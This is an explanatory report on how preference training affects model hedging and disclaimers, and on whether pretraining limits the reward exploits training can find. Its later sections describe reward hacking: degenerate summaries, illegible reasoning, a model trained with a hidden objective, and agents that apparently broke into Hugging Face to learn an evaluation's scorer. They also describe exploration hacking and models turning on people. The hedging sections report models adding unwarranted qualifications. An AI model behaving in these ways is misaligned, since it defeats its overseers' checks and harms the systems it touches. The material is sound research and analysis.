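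- "Probably not." This contains an uncertainty marker, like "may" or "I think".
- "I am not a food safety professional." This is a standard disclaimer, which would fit a thousand other questions equally well.
- "Some people eat it and others throw it away, so the choice is yours." This refuses to take a side.
- "Leftover rice can carry risks in certain circumstances." This is vague, and nobody could prove it wrong.

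Training could remove the first kind of hedging and add the second, so a finding about one kind is weak evidence about the others. Most of the measurements concern uncertainty markers.

### Fewer words of doubt

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) gave multiple-choice questions to nine GPT, Llama 2 and Claude models from 2023. They counted weakeners, such as "maybe", and strengtheners, such as "I'm certain". When the prompt didn't ask for reasoning or a level of certainty, only 5% of answers contained either. When it did, 20% of answers contained a strengthener and 14% a weakener.

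To find out where this preference came from, the researchers compared three OpenAI models. The base model davinci and the supervised fine-tuned model text-davinci-002 both used more weakeners than strengtheners. text-davinci-003, which had been through RLHF, used more strengtheners. The Llama 2 family shifted in the same direction, although its smallest chat model still used more weakeners.

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) compares models trained with PPO or DPO to the same models just before that stage. When asked to state their confidence as a score, the earlier versions gave a wide range of scores, while the later ones gave mostly high scores. Demonstrations can't explain this difference, because any training on them came before both versions.

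The evidence on the other side is older and thinner, and comes mainly from two OpenAI sources. InstructGPT gave its hedged answer about the pumpkin after OpenAI had told raters to reward humility. The *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety report that accompanied GPT-4 in 2023, states that the model "still displays a tendency to hedge". Neither source compares its model with the version from just before preference training, so neither shows that this stage increased hedging. The results on both sides could still be right, because a multiple-choice question has one correct answer, while a question about a pumpkin has several reasonable ones.

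### How strongly raters dislike doubt

Zhou and colleagues also tested a public reward model on questions about capital cities. Plain answers scored 4.03 on average, answers with strengtheners 0.82, and answers with weakeners −1.86. If the gap between two scores is the log-odds of a rater's choice, these averages imply that raters would choose a plain answer over a weakened one about 360 times as often as the reverse.

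The comparisons used to train it show a much smaller bias against expressions of doubt. Weakeners appeared in 4.47% of the responses that raters chose and 5.02% of those they rejected. Strengtheners were also slightly more common in rejected responses, so the raters seem to have disliked doubt without particularly liking certainty. The nine models' weakened answers were right less often than their strengthened ones, and if the same is true in the training data, raters may have rejected some hedged responses because they were wrong rather than because they were hedged.

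The reward model therefore seems to have exaggerated a weak preference. But people might also strongly prefer a plain answer when the question is about a capital city. The researchers didn't ask raters to choose between the same answers, so we can't tell how much of the gap is reward-model error.

The bias persists in newer reward models. Fein and colleagues tested five, including the one Zhou and colleagues had used, on pairs of answers that differed only in an opening such as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". When the answer was wrong, all five models significantly preferred the direct version, though a sensible judge should prefer the one that admits doubt. Hedging the correct answer reduced the models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong one by an average of 22.6%.

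The researchers then removed the direction in each reward model's internal activity that separated hedged answers from direct ones. Afterwards, each model scored direct answers higher on questions where its original ranking had been correct, and hedged answers higher where it had been wrong. The models evidently had some information about when doubt was appropriate, but their general bias against hedging had masked it.

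### Qualifications on request

Current models show the clearest increase in hedging, and it involves whole sentences rather than words like "maybe". In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to revise 77 paragraphs from computer science papers written before ChatGPT so that each would hold up under peer review. Another model then looked for ungrounded qualifications, sentences that restrict or question a claim without support in the material the writer had. In a second task, the models wrote paragraphs from a sheet listing a paper's methods and results.

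The table gives ungrounded qualifications per 1,000 words. Each one is a sentence, so these figures aren't comparable with counts of hedge words.

| Writer | Revising an analysis of results | Writing an analysis from evidence | Writing a discussion from evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers' authors | 0.4 | 1.5 | 3.8 |
| GPT-4o | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.7 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.8 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
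| GPT-6 Astra | 13.0 | 5.2 | 9.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.5 |

The method almost guaranteed the authors' low 0.4 in the first column, because the coder checked each original paragraph against itself, so a limitation that the authors mentioned usually counted as grounded. That column is good evidence of differences between models, but it greatly overstates the gap between models and people. The other two columns have the opposite problem, because the authors knew things about their work that the sheet left out, so some of their well-founded doubts counted as ungrounded. By that measure, GPT-6 Astra wrote about three times as many ungrounded qualifications as the authors, and every other model wrote fewer than the authors.

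The number of such qualifications depended heavily on the prompt. No model added them when the researchers asked only for polishing. They were most common when the prompt asked the model to address a reviewer's likely concerns. In Astra, asking for scientific accuracy without mentioning review produced about 80% as many as asking for text that would withstand peer review. Asking the model to maximize the chance of acceptance had much less effect. So the habit is closer to a response to being asked to check claims than to a general style.

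Repeated criticism increases hedging. Liao and colleagues had models review a paragraph, revise it and then review it again. After one round, the three GPT models tested had retracted 11–25% of the paragraph's claims, compared with 1.2% for Claude Opus 5.5. Where the original stated that a network was more stable, one revision read "we therefore do not claim" that it was. *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (2026) reports a milder version of this effect. Teams of AI agents that could send a draft back for revision wrote reports with 5.0 hedges per 1,000 words, compared with 3.3 for teams without that hierarchy.

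Some of this caution was justified. Two PhD students checked Astra's changes against the full papers, and nearly all the retractions they agreed on concerned overstated claims or explanations of results. Of 60 added qualifications they checked, mostly Astra's, both students judged 36 redundant, 16 warranted and 3 wrong.

Academics also write defensively when they expect criticism, so this form of hedging is human. The authors had written these paragraphs for reviewers too, so the paragraphs match Astra's incentive better than most human baselines do. But nobody asked the authors to revise them with a reviewer's objections in mind. Until someone does, Astra's qualifications look like an amplified human tendency, though the rate may be new. Liao and colleagues can't tell which part of training produced the qualifications, and the later GPT versions ran with high reasoning effort, so training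 may not be the only difference between those versions and GPT-4o.

### What AI reviewers reward

Two studies of AI reviewers appear to contradict each other about whether hedging raises scores. Liao and colleagues had two models score the paragraphs before and after another model removed only the qualifications. The overall score dropped by 0.82 points out of 10. The drop was larger when the cuts removed more words, so lost content may explain part of it. Four PhD students, however, found Astra's qualified paragraphs harder to read than its polished ones. They rated the authors' apparent certainty at 3.38 out of 5 in the qualified versions, versus 4.35 in the polished ones.

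Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Style over Substance*, rewrote 504 machine-learning papers in more and less confident language while trying to keep the content the same. In the less confident version, for example, "poses a clear methodological challenge" becomes "appears challenging". AI reviewers preferred the confident versions, but the rewriting may have weakened some claims as well as their wording. An automatic check of factual consistency gave the less confident papers the lowest score (0.895 out of 1), and removing the hedges and boosters only raised it to 0.935.

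Macharla Vasu and colleagues made the wording more tentative, whereas Liao and colleagues removed statements about what the evidence doesn't show. An AI reviewer can therefore penalize "appears" and reward "these results do not establish the cause" without contradiction. A developer who used such reviewers to provide the reward could train a model to use confident wording while claiming less. Human readers in the small study disliked the extra qualifications, so that combination would come from the AI reviewers and not from people's taste.

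### Counting hedges in model and human writing

Corpus studies usually find that models hedge less than people. *Taking a stance* (Jiang and Hyland, 2026) compared 145 argumentative essays by British students with 145 that GPT-4 wrote on the same topics. The students used 21.25 hedges per 1,000 words and GPT-4 used 7.46. GPT-4 also used fewer boosters, words like "certainly" that express conviction (3.05 per 1,000 words, compared with the students' 9.88).

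The word "would" accounts for much of the gap, making up 36% of the students' hedges but only 3% of GPT-4's. It doesn't necessarily express doubt. In an essay on whether to ban boxing, "a ban would cost jobs" is a natural way to discuss something that hasn't happened. Without "would", the rates are about 13.6 for students and 7.2 for GPT-4, which reduces the ratio from 2.8 to 1.9. GPT-4 used "often" 2.7 times as frequently as the students did. The researchers had also told GPT-4 to write persuasively as an expert, which could have reduced its hedging.

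Research articles give a different baseline. In *Change of attitude*, Hyland and Jiang (2016) counted hedges in papers from four fields and checked each case by hand. In 2015 the rates ranged from 12.6 per 1,000 words in electrical engineering to 14.9 in sociology. The rate in applied linguistics fell from 20.1 in 1965 to 12.9 in 2015, so the baseline also depends on the year of the comparison text.

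Expert advice is the closest baseline to what people ask chat models for, but this report has no comparable count for it. The last row of the table uses an invented rate to show what could happen.

| Human baseline | Hedges per 1,000 words | GPT-4 essays' rate as a multiple of the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Student essays | 21.25 | 0.35 |
| Research articles, 2015 | 12.6–14.9 | 0.50–0.59 |
| Expert advice (invented) | 4 | 1.9 |

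The same essays, with a rate of 7.46, appear to hedge too little compared with the students' work or the research articles, and too much compared with the advice. A proper comparison with the advice would need GPT-4's rate when it gives advice, which could be quite different from its rate in essays. The ELEPHANT results suggest that models hedge more than people when giving advice, since the models' replies used indirect or hedged language far more often than people's did.

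Hedge counts from different studies are comparable only if the studies use the same word list. Macharla Vasu and colleagues found 1.5 hedges per 1,000 words in recent machine-learning papers, an eighth of the 2015 figure, but this difference doesn't show that researchers have become less cautious. Jiang and Hyland's list of 140 stance markers includes hedges such as "would" and "often", and a study that uses a shorter list will count fewer.

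*SciZoom* (2026) counts ten hedges, such as "may" and "suggest", in machine-learning abstracts from before and after language models came into use. Hedges fell from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words, while assertive words such as "demonstrate" and "establish" stayed level. The paper interprets this pattern as consistent with models removing expressions of caution. However, some of the decline may have happened without models, since *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) cites a 2023 study that found hedges declining over time and linked this to a more promotional style of science writing.

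These lists would also miss most of the hedging that Liao and colleagues found. One of their examples of an ungrounded qualification is that some gains "do not by themselves establish" a conclusion. That example contains none of the ten hedges in *SciZoom*, and "establish" is on that paper's list of assertive words. If researchers start revising with models like Astra, counting the words on these lists could make their writing appear more assertive when they are weakening their claims.

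### Disclaimers that come from a policy

A disclaimer can become common without any rater preferring it. A developer worried about medical advice might write a rule that answers about drugs must recommend seeing a doctor. Contractors would follow the rule when writing demonstrations, or an automatic grader would check for the recommendation. The chat model would then learn the disclaimer because the developer asked for it, rather than because raters amplified it or optimization discovered it.

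The GPT-4 system card fits this explanation only loosely. OpenAI described changes meant to make the model refuse prohibited requests more firmly and be more open to safe ones, then mentioned that the model still tended to hedge, which reads more like an unwanted side effect than a policy. A press summary, BetaNews' *The real risks of OpenAI's GPT-4*, describes hedging and refusing to answer as a communication style "trained into" the model. This goes further than OpenAI's statement, and the summary doesn't identify a rule or a stage of training.

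InstructGPT is a mixed case because OpenAI's instruction to reward humility affected the model through the raters' judgments. To separate the instruction's effect from the raters' own taste, researchers could give the same pairs of answers to two groups of raters and show the instruction to only one group. If only that group preferred the hedged answers, the hedging would have come from the instruction.

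When a disclaimer appears, how it is worded, and which subjects it covers would also help show whether it came from a rule or from raters' preferences. A disclaimer that comes from a rule should appear once the model has trained on demonstrations written under that rule, use nearly the same words each time, and appear mostly in the subjects the rule covers. One that raters reward would probably become more common during preference training and spread to subjects where they happened to like it.

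Policy could also explain some refusals to take a side, for example if a developer asked for balance on political questions. In the study of endorsement by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, the typical model took no explicit position on most requests for advice. Most of those requests were presumably personal, so a rule about politics wouldn't explain many of these replies. The replies also may not have been evasive, since a useful answer to a personal problem can list practical steps without approving or disapproving of anyone. The reward model is a more likely source of vague claims, since in tests by Bharadwaj and colleagues it chose vague answers far more often than people did.

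Disclaimers that come from a rule have human counterparts. Pharmacists and financial advisers repeat standard warnings because an employer or a regulator requires them to. The setting may be new, though, if a model gives a drug warning to someone who asked only how to spell the drug's name.

### Doubt that carries information

How useful hedging is depends on which answers a model hedges. Suppose two models each answer 100 questions, get 20 wrong, and hedge on 20 answers. The first hedges on 15 of its wrong answers and 5 of its right ones. Its hedged answers are wrong 75% of the time and its plain answers about 6% of the time, so a reader knows which ones to check. The second hedges at random, so its hedged and plain answers are both wrong 20% of the time, but counting hedges in a corpus would give the two models the same score.

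When the models that Zhou and colleagues tested expressed certainty, their answers were right 53% of the time. When they expressed uncertainty, their answers were right 32% of the time, and guessing would give 25%. The wording was somewhat informative, but a reader who trusted every confident answer would have been wrong almost half the time.

Preference training can affect a model's words and its probabilities differently. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) reports that RLHF generally made Llama 70B's answer probabilities worse at predicting whether its answers were correct. In several strong models trained with RLHF, the confidence a model stated in words was often a better predictor than its probabilities. Researchers who find that training makes a model overconfident should therefore specify which kind of confidence they measured.

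People tend to treat an answer without hedges as a confident one. In another experiment by Zhou and colleagues, people decided whether to rely on an AI agent's answers to trivia questions or look them up. They relied on plain answers nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on answers with strengtheners, but looked up the answer about 90% of the time when it came with a weakener. When the agent's hedges matched its errors, participants made the right choice in 97% of rounds. OpenAI warned that GPT-4's cautious manner might instead make people trust it too much, which is a particular danger if the model isn't cautious when it's wrong.

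People don't always hedge out of doubt. Jiang and Hyland define a hedge as a sign of reluctance to be categorical, which may come from uncertainty or from concern about how readers will react. So a model that hedges on answers it reliably gets right could be doing what polite or nervous people do. To find out whether models do this more than people, researchers would have to give both the same questions and compare how often each group's hedged and plain answers are wrong. Zhou and colleagues measured these error rates only for models.

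## Whether pretraining limits what reward can find

Padding, undeserved praise and defensive qualifications all have human counterparts, even where a model carries them further than people do. This can seem reassuring about training on reward in general, because developers who know how people behave would know roughly what to look for. The reasoning has four steps:

1. Training on reward can reinforce only behaviour that the model tries.
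2. A model pretrained on human text tries human-like things.
3. So the exploits that training finds will be human-like.
4. So they will be mild, or at least easy to recognize.

An *exploit* here is behaviour that raises the reward without doing what the developers wanted. Suppose a program grades a model's answers to homework problems. The model might copy the answer key, which is a human-like exploit because students do it too. It might also add a meaningless string of symbols that happens to make the program award full marks, which no student would think of doing.

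The argument has two weaknesses. If a model's attempts are human-like only most of the time, reward can still reinforce the occasional strange one. And even if every exploit is human-like, it doesn't follow that the exploits are mild unless the things people do are mild.

### Who accepts which parts

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who expects advanced AI to be extremely dangerous, describes post-training in current models as favouring some pretrained patterns of behaviour over others rather than building new ones from scratch. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he illustrates this with made-up probabilities that a model will correctly prove a difficult theorem: 10⁻⁵⁰ before any training, 0.1% after pretraining, 1% after training on human or AI feedback, and 30% after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

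On a logarithmic scale, pretraining accounts for about 95% of that improvement. But the remaining 5% is a 300-fold increase, enough to take a behaviour from one in a thousand responses to nearly a third of them. So pretraining could supply almost all of a model's abilities while reward still determined which of its rarer behaviours became routine.

Byrnes also gives reasons to doubt that pretrained models try only human-like things. The models can respond to unfamiliar prompts in ways that people wouldn't, as when users trick them into ignoring their safety training. Their training text also includes fiction and data dumps as well as records of what people do. Byrnes adds that his description of post-training may stop being true if developers scale up reinforcement learning enough.

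Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose are more optimistic, putting the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1% in their essay *AI is easy to control*. Byrnes quotes several of their arguments in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023). One is that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters, would make a secret plan to kill people less likely, because the circuitry behind the plan could do something more useful. Like the four-step argument, this supports the conclusion that models will be manageable, but it relies on what training removes from a model rather than on what training never finds.

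Byrnes mainly replies that their essay applies only to AI trained much like current language models. He finds many of the optimistic claims about such AI plausible, along with many of the pessimistic ones. *I’m Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* raises a related difficulty. Pretraining text contains no examples of a superintelligent AI, so a model trained to that level would have to extrapolate from a human-like character, and the result might not stay human-like.

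### Whether training extends what a model tries

The claim that reward reinforces only what a model tries nearly describes how the usual algorithms work, since they learn from responses the model generates. Textbook proofs that reinforcement learning finds the best behaviour typically assume that the learner keeps trying every action, which no language model could do. People disagree about whether a model tries a wider range of things as training continues.

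Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this using models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answers and no reward model is needed. For mathematics, they compared Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained on maths problems. Most of the trained versions were rewarded only for correct answers. They gave each model k attempts at each problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt was right.

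With one attempt per problem, the trained models did better than the base models, but with tens or hundreds, the base models overtook them on every benchmark. On Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at 128 attempts. More attempts also give a model more chances to guess the right answer, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest grade-school problems that the models could solve. Each model had answered 25 of these correctly. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of its 25, and the trained model for 23.

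Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning made correct reasoning more frequent but did not give the model abilities that the base model lacked, whereas training on a stronger model's solutions did. They attribute this limit to current methods, not to reinforcement learning itself, and call for longer training, better exploration and tasks with many rounds of interaction.

The result supports the idea that reward mostly selects from existing behaviour, but it doesn't show that this behaviour is human-like. When Yue and colleagues gave the base models no worked examples, the models often produced badly formatted or nonsensical responses, which a faulty reward could have reinforced as easily as correct solutions. Pretraining alone did not set the limit in the coding tests, because the starting models had already had further training. One had been trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1,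 which was itself trained with reinforcement learning.

The best-known reply is *ProRL* (2025), in which Liu, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. On some tasks, the trained model solved problems that the starting model failed however many attempts it had, and the gains were largest where the starting model had been weakest. On some maths benchmarks, however, the trained model could solve a narrower range of problems than the starting model, as Yue and colleagues had found. The tally by Wu and colleagues mentioned earlier used a later model from the same series, which lost more problems than it gained.

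ProRL used a KL penalty, but the researchers periodically reset it to measure distance from a recent version of the model instead of the original. Such a penalty limits how far a model moves between resets, but the model can still end up far from the original after many resets.

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, calls whether pretraining limits what reward can find a fundamental and unresolved question. It describes a view on which both sides are partly right, because reinforcement learning sharpens what a model can already do but may also produce new behaviour near the limit of its abilities.

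*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) gives one reason the totals can mislead. It tracked individual problems through training and found that the model became able to solve a meaningful fraction of those it had failed in all 256 attempts, including on a benchmark held out of training. But it lost the ability to solve a larger number of other problems. A model that gains 10 problems and loses 20 has a lower total, even though it has learned to solve new ones. When the researchers limited training updates to the hardest problems, the total rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. For anyone worried about exploits, the gains matter more than the total, because a new exploit is still a problem even if the model has forgotten an old one.

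Sharpening can produce behavior that looks new. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of completing a chain of reasoning falls exponentially with its length. Suppose a solution has 20 steps, and a model gets each right 60% of the time. It completes the solution about once in 27,000 attempts and has less than a 1% chance of completing it even once in 256 attempts. If training on easier problems raises its accuracy to 95% a step, it succeeds in 36% of attempts, even though it could already take every step before that training. An exploit made of 20 ordinary steps could appear in the same way, and people who had seen each step might still not anticipate the whole exploit.

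*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found that most of the internal features that training strengthened already existed in the base model, but 13 seemed to emerge during training. The scores of these 13 for involvement in reasoning began near zero and rose steadily. The paper suggests that training built them from scratch, although a feature could also score near zero because the model was using it for something else.

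*LUMOS* (2026) compared reinforcement learning with training on worked solutions. At 7 billion parameters, the model trained by reinforcement learning solved 74% of a set of unseen grade-school problems, while the model trained on worked solutions solved 18%. The gap was much smaller at 32 billion. *LUMOS* interprets this as evidence that reinforcement learning builds real ability in small models but mainly makes existing ability more reliable in larger ones. That is plausible, but these are scores for a single attempt, which rise whether training builds new ability or makes existing ability more reliable.

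*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a curriculum can take a model beyond what its base model can do. This is consistent with the earlier result that partial credit made an apparently impossible programming task learnable.

Reward still reinforces only what a model tries, but what it tries changes during training. How far it changes depends on how long training lasts and whether partial progress increases the reward, as it nearly always does when the reward is learned. Exploits may also be much easier to find than proofs, because a proof has to be right at every step, while a single phrase may be enough to raise a reward model's score.

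A KL penalty is the usual way to keep training from moving a model too far from its starting behaviour. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) explains that the penalty is especially high when training makes a behaviour common that the starting model almost never showed. Suppose training raises the probability of one response from one in a million to 50%, and of another from 40% to 90%. Both gain 50 percentage points, but the penalty for the first change is about 11 times as large. The same paper warns that this protection may be unreliable when the starting model only predicts trusted behaviour, because in an unfamiliar situation such a model has to assign some probability to many things that the people it learned from would not do.

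### Text that no person would write

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) at OpenAI trained models to summarize Reddit posts, using a reward model trained on human comparisons. They varied the KL penalty, which restrains how far a model moves from its starting point, to optimize more or less heavily. People preferred the new summaries after mild optimization, but liked them less and less as optimization increased, even though the reward model's predicted ratings kept rising. Eventually, the reward model gave higher scores to the summaries people disliked.

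The most heavily optimized summaries were bizarre. They repeated the same agitated formula for many posts, saying that someone "stubbornly postponees" something, with several question marks, and then making a crude plea to change some "policy". One described a 28-year-old man who had put off taking up gymnastics.

The slang and the pleading probably came from Reddit, where people do write like this when they are upset. But a person asked to summarize hundreds of unrelated posts would not turn them all into the same complaint. The formula was therefore new in form, even though it was built from human language, and the argument fails when a learned reward is optimized heavily with a weak penalty. The researchers produced the text to study this failure, not to build a summarizer for anyone to use.

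The later experiment by Gao and colleagues, in which a large reward model stood in for the raters, measured how quality rises and falls under such pressure. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the true score changes roughly as follows:

best-of-n: d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × log d)

Here a describes the early improvement, and b describes how quickly it turns into decline. Both vary smoothly with the size of the reward model, and performance declined less with larger reward models. Most of the reinforcement-learning runs had no KL penalty.

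These curves measure quality, so they can't show when text stops looking human. But they help explain why mild methods rarely produce anything odd. Choosing the best of 1,000 responses moves a model only about 5.9 nats of KL divergence from where it started. Reinforcement learning can move it much further, so a researcher who had used only best-of-n sampling might wrongly conclude that strange exploits don't exist.

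More recent examples come from reasoning text, which a model writes before its answer. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero (2025) directly from a base model, with rule-based rewards for correct answers and for following a required format, so there was no learned reward model to exploit. The KL penalty was small, and DeepSeek replaced the reference model every 400 steps. R1-Zero's reasoning became hard to read, and it mixed languages. For its successor, R1, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly reduced performance.

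Bilingual people also switch languages, so mixing them is not especially alien. Other reported behavior is harder to match with anything human. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) includes reasoning from OpenAI's o3 that repeats words such as "disclaim", "overshadow" and "illusions" in strings with no ordinary meaning. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) found that most of the 14 reasoning models it studied, apart from Claude models, sometimes wrote illegible reasoning and then a readable answer. The problem was worse on harder questions. OpenAI has not published the penalty or the full reward it used for o3, so outsiders cannot tell how much pressure produced the repetitive strings.

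It is unclear whether the strange text helps these models. When Jose made models rely on only the legible parts of their reasoning, accuracy fell by 53%, which suggests that the illegible parts helped. But when he sampled repeated attempts at the same question, the less legible attempts were just as likely to be right. The text may have drifted only because the reward depended on the answer and not the prose. If so, training did not find a strange exploit. But the model was no longer trying only human-like things, so later rounds of training would have had stranger material to select from.

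### Exploits learned from a description

Exploration also depends on the text a model was trained on. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere built a model with a known hidden aim to test whether auditors would discover it. They trained the model on invented documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it in settings that rewarded exploiting some of these biases. The model went on to exploit others that had appeared only in the documents, including by adding chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong.

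The model had a very large hint, and the study wasn't designed to test whether ordinary training would have led it to chocolate without it. The study is therefore poor evidence that a model discovers such exploits through trial and error when trained on reward, but it does show that a model doesn't always need trial and error to find them.

An example with invented numbers shows how much a description could matter. Suppose a model adds chocolate to one savoury recipe in 10,000, and doing so has the same reward advantage of 3 as in the earlier examples. Under the reweighting formula, the reward would raise that share to only about 0.2%. If training on the documents had first raised the share to 5%, the same reward would raise it to 51%.

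This stretches the meaning of "human-like". A person can describe putting chocolate in everything to please a reward model, even though cooks don't do this, and a model can act on the description. The web now contains a large literature on reward models' weaknesses, some of which may be in newer models' training data. If pretraining limits exploration to what people have *described*, the limit is much looser than one set by what people do, and it loosens each time someone publishes a new exploit.

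### What familiar habits prove

People who use chat models mostly see familiar habits. This could be because models can find only familiar exploits, or because training usually stops before it reaches the strange ones. Developers add penalties, end runs early and discard versions that behave oddly. Suppose training produces 75 familiar exploits and 25 strange ones. Strange exploits are conspicuous, so developers remove 80% of them but only 20% of the familiar ones. The released model has 60 familiar exploits and 5 strange ones, so its users would see a set that is 92% familiar, up from 75% before the removals.

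Developers remove some unwanted habits. OpenAI filtered mentions of goblins out of its training data, and DeepSeek added a reward to stop R1 mixing languages. Companies seldom publish the model versions they discard, so outsiders can't work out what share of habits are exaggerated human tendencies rather than new products of optimization.

Familiar habits in released models are only weak evidence that pretraining limits what reward can find. Under one hypothesis, *limited exploration*, a pretrained model finds familiar exploits even when training pushes hard. Under the other, *limited pressure*, strange exploits are within reach, but training as companies practise it usually stops short of them. As an illustration, suppose the probability that a habit in a released model will be familiar is 0.95 under limited exploration and 0.90 under limited pressure. Observing a familiar habit then favours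 limited exploration by only 1.06 to 1, so someone who began undecided between the two should now be 51% confident in it.

Ten independent habits would raise the ratio to about 1.7 to 1. But verbosity, flattery and hedging are far from independent, because the same companies use similar raters, methods and filters for all of them. A strange habit would be more informative. Under the same assumptions, its probability is 0.05 if exploration is limited and 0.10 if pressure is limited, a ratio of 2 to 1 in favour of limited pressure.

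Experiments that remove the restraints are much better tests. Suppose that when training pushes hard, the probability of familiar exploits is 0.90 if limited exploration is the explanation and only 0.30 if limited pressure is. A strange result would then favour limited pressure by 0.70 to 0.10, or 7 to 1. The formulaic Reddit summaries are one such result. They don't settle what would happen today, because they come from an old model and an early reward model, and a better reward model might have been harder to exploit. Even so, one such experiment deserves more weight than a long list of familiar habits in released products.

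How a habit is new also affects what it says about the argument.

| How the habit differs from human writing | Example | Bearing on the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Somewhat stronger | Longer answers | Fits it, but fits limited pressure almost as well |
| New in rate or degree | "Underscore" at 29 times the base model's rate | Allows human-like exploration, but makes mildness less safe to assume |
| New in setting | Goblins in unrelated answers | Suggests that human text reveals which behaviours to expect but not where |
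| New in form | The formulaic Reddit summaries | Contradicts the claim that exploits will be human-like |

By this measure, the evidence on verbosity does little to help either side, because almost any account would predict longer answers. Agreement with every user in turn is more of a problem for the argument. Each reply is ordinary, but to predict the pattern, people would have had to think about how a model differs from a person, who has opinions.

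### Human-like and harmful

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. It judged that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation's scorer worked.

People have long broken into computers and stolen exam papers, so the intrusion fits the claim that exploits will be human-like, although hundreds of agents working together may be new in degree. The agents were taking part in a hacking test, so they were already likely to try break-ins, and reward wouldn't have had to produce any exotic behaviour. The intrusion also shows why the claim is so little reassurance, since a model that only did things with a human precedent could still commit fraud, sabotage and espionage.

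A strange habit can also be harmless. If a reward model gives higher scores to text with redundant spaces, a chat model trained with it could learn to add them. No person has this habit, but the worst result would be untidy text.

Human-like exploits aren't always easy to recognize, either. Anyone who read the Reddit summaries could see that they were flawed, but flattery is harder to notice because it resembles good manners. OpenAI released its GPT-4o update despite its testers' doubts. A monitor that looks for unusual behaviour would probably catch a meaningless string of symbols sooner than a well-written excuse.

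The difficulty is greater when the question is why a model did something. *shaping the exploration of the motivation space*, an essay on reinforcement learning, distinguishes exploring actions from exploring motives. If one model gives honest answers because it is disposed to be honest, and another does so because graders reward honesty, both earn the same score, so training on outcomes can almost never distinguish them. The essay also mentions *exploration hacking*, in which a model that understands its situation controls what it tries in order to influence what training reinforces. The model itself would then limit exploration, in addition to the limits set by pretraining.

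In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes applies a similar point to the stages of training. He argues that selecting for nice behaviour can't distinguish a model that will stay nice from one that will turn on people when it has the chance. He thinks most current models are of the first kind because they imitate people, whose niceness usually lasts. He worries that rewarding models for solving problems by any means available will favour lying and cheating. He bases this partly on theory and partly on users' reports that reasoning models cheat more than their predecessors, and he acknowledges that some early training environments contained bugs that rewarded cheating.

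In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), he extends the worry to artificial superintelligence (ASI). He argues that imitating people keeps current models fairly mild but can't take them far beyond what people have already worked out. In the comments, he imagines millions of models sealed in a box for the equivalent of thousands of years, where they develop new sciences. Some process inside the box would have to determine which ideas to keep. He thinks only selection by results could do this for so long, and that the influence of pretraining would gradually fade.

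A reader replied that people also invent things by keeping what works, and most of them aren't ruthless, so a model might learn to do it the way people do. Byrnes answered that a model can imitate a person as they are today, or the same person after a month of studying category theory. He doesn't think it can imitate the learning in between, at least not in a way that would extend to a subject absent from its training data. The same reader objected that developers now devote a growing share of training to reinforcement learning, so papers from before that shift, including the one by Yue and colleagues that Byrnes cites, may soon stop describing new models accurately. If so, the evidence that pretraining limits what reward can find is weakest for the newest models, where those limits matter most.
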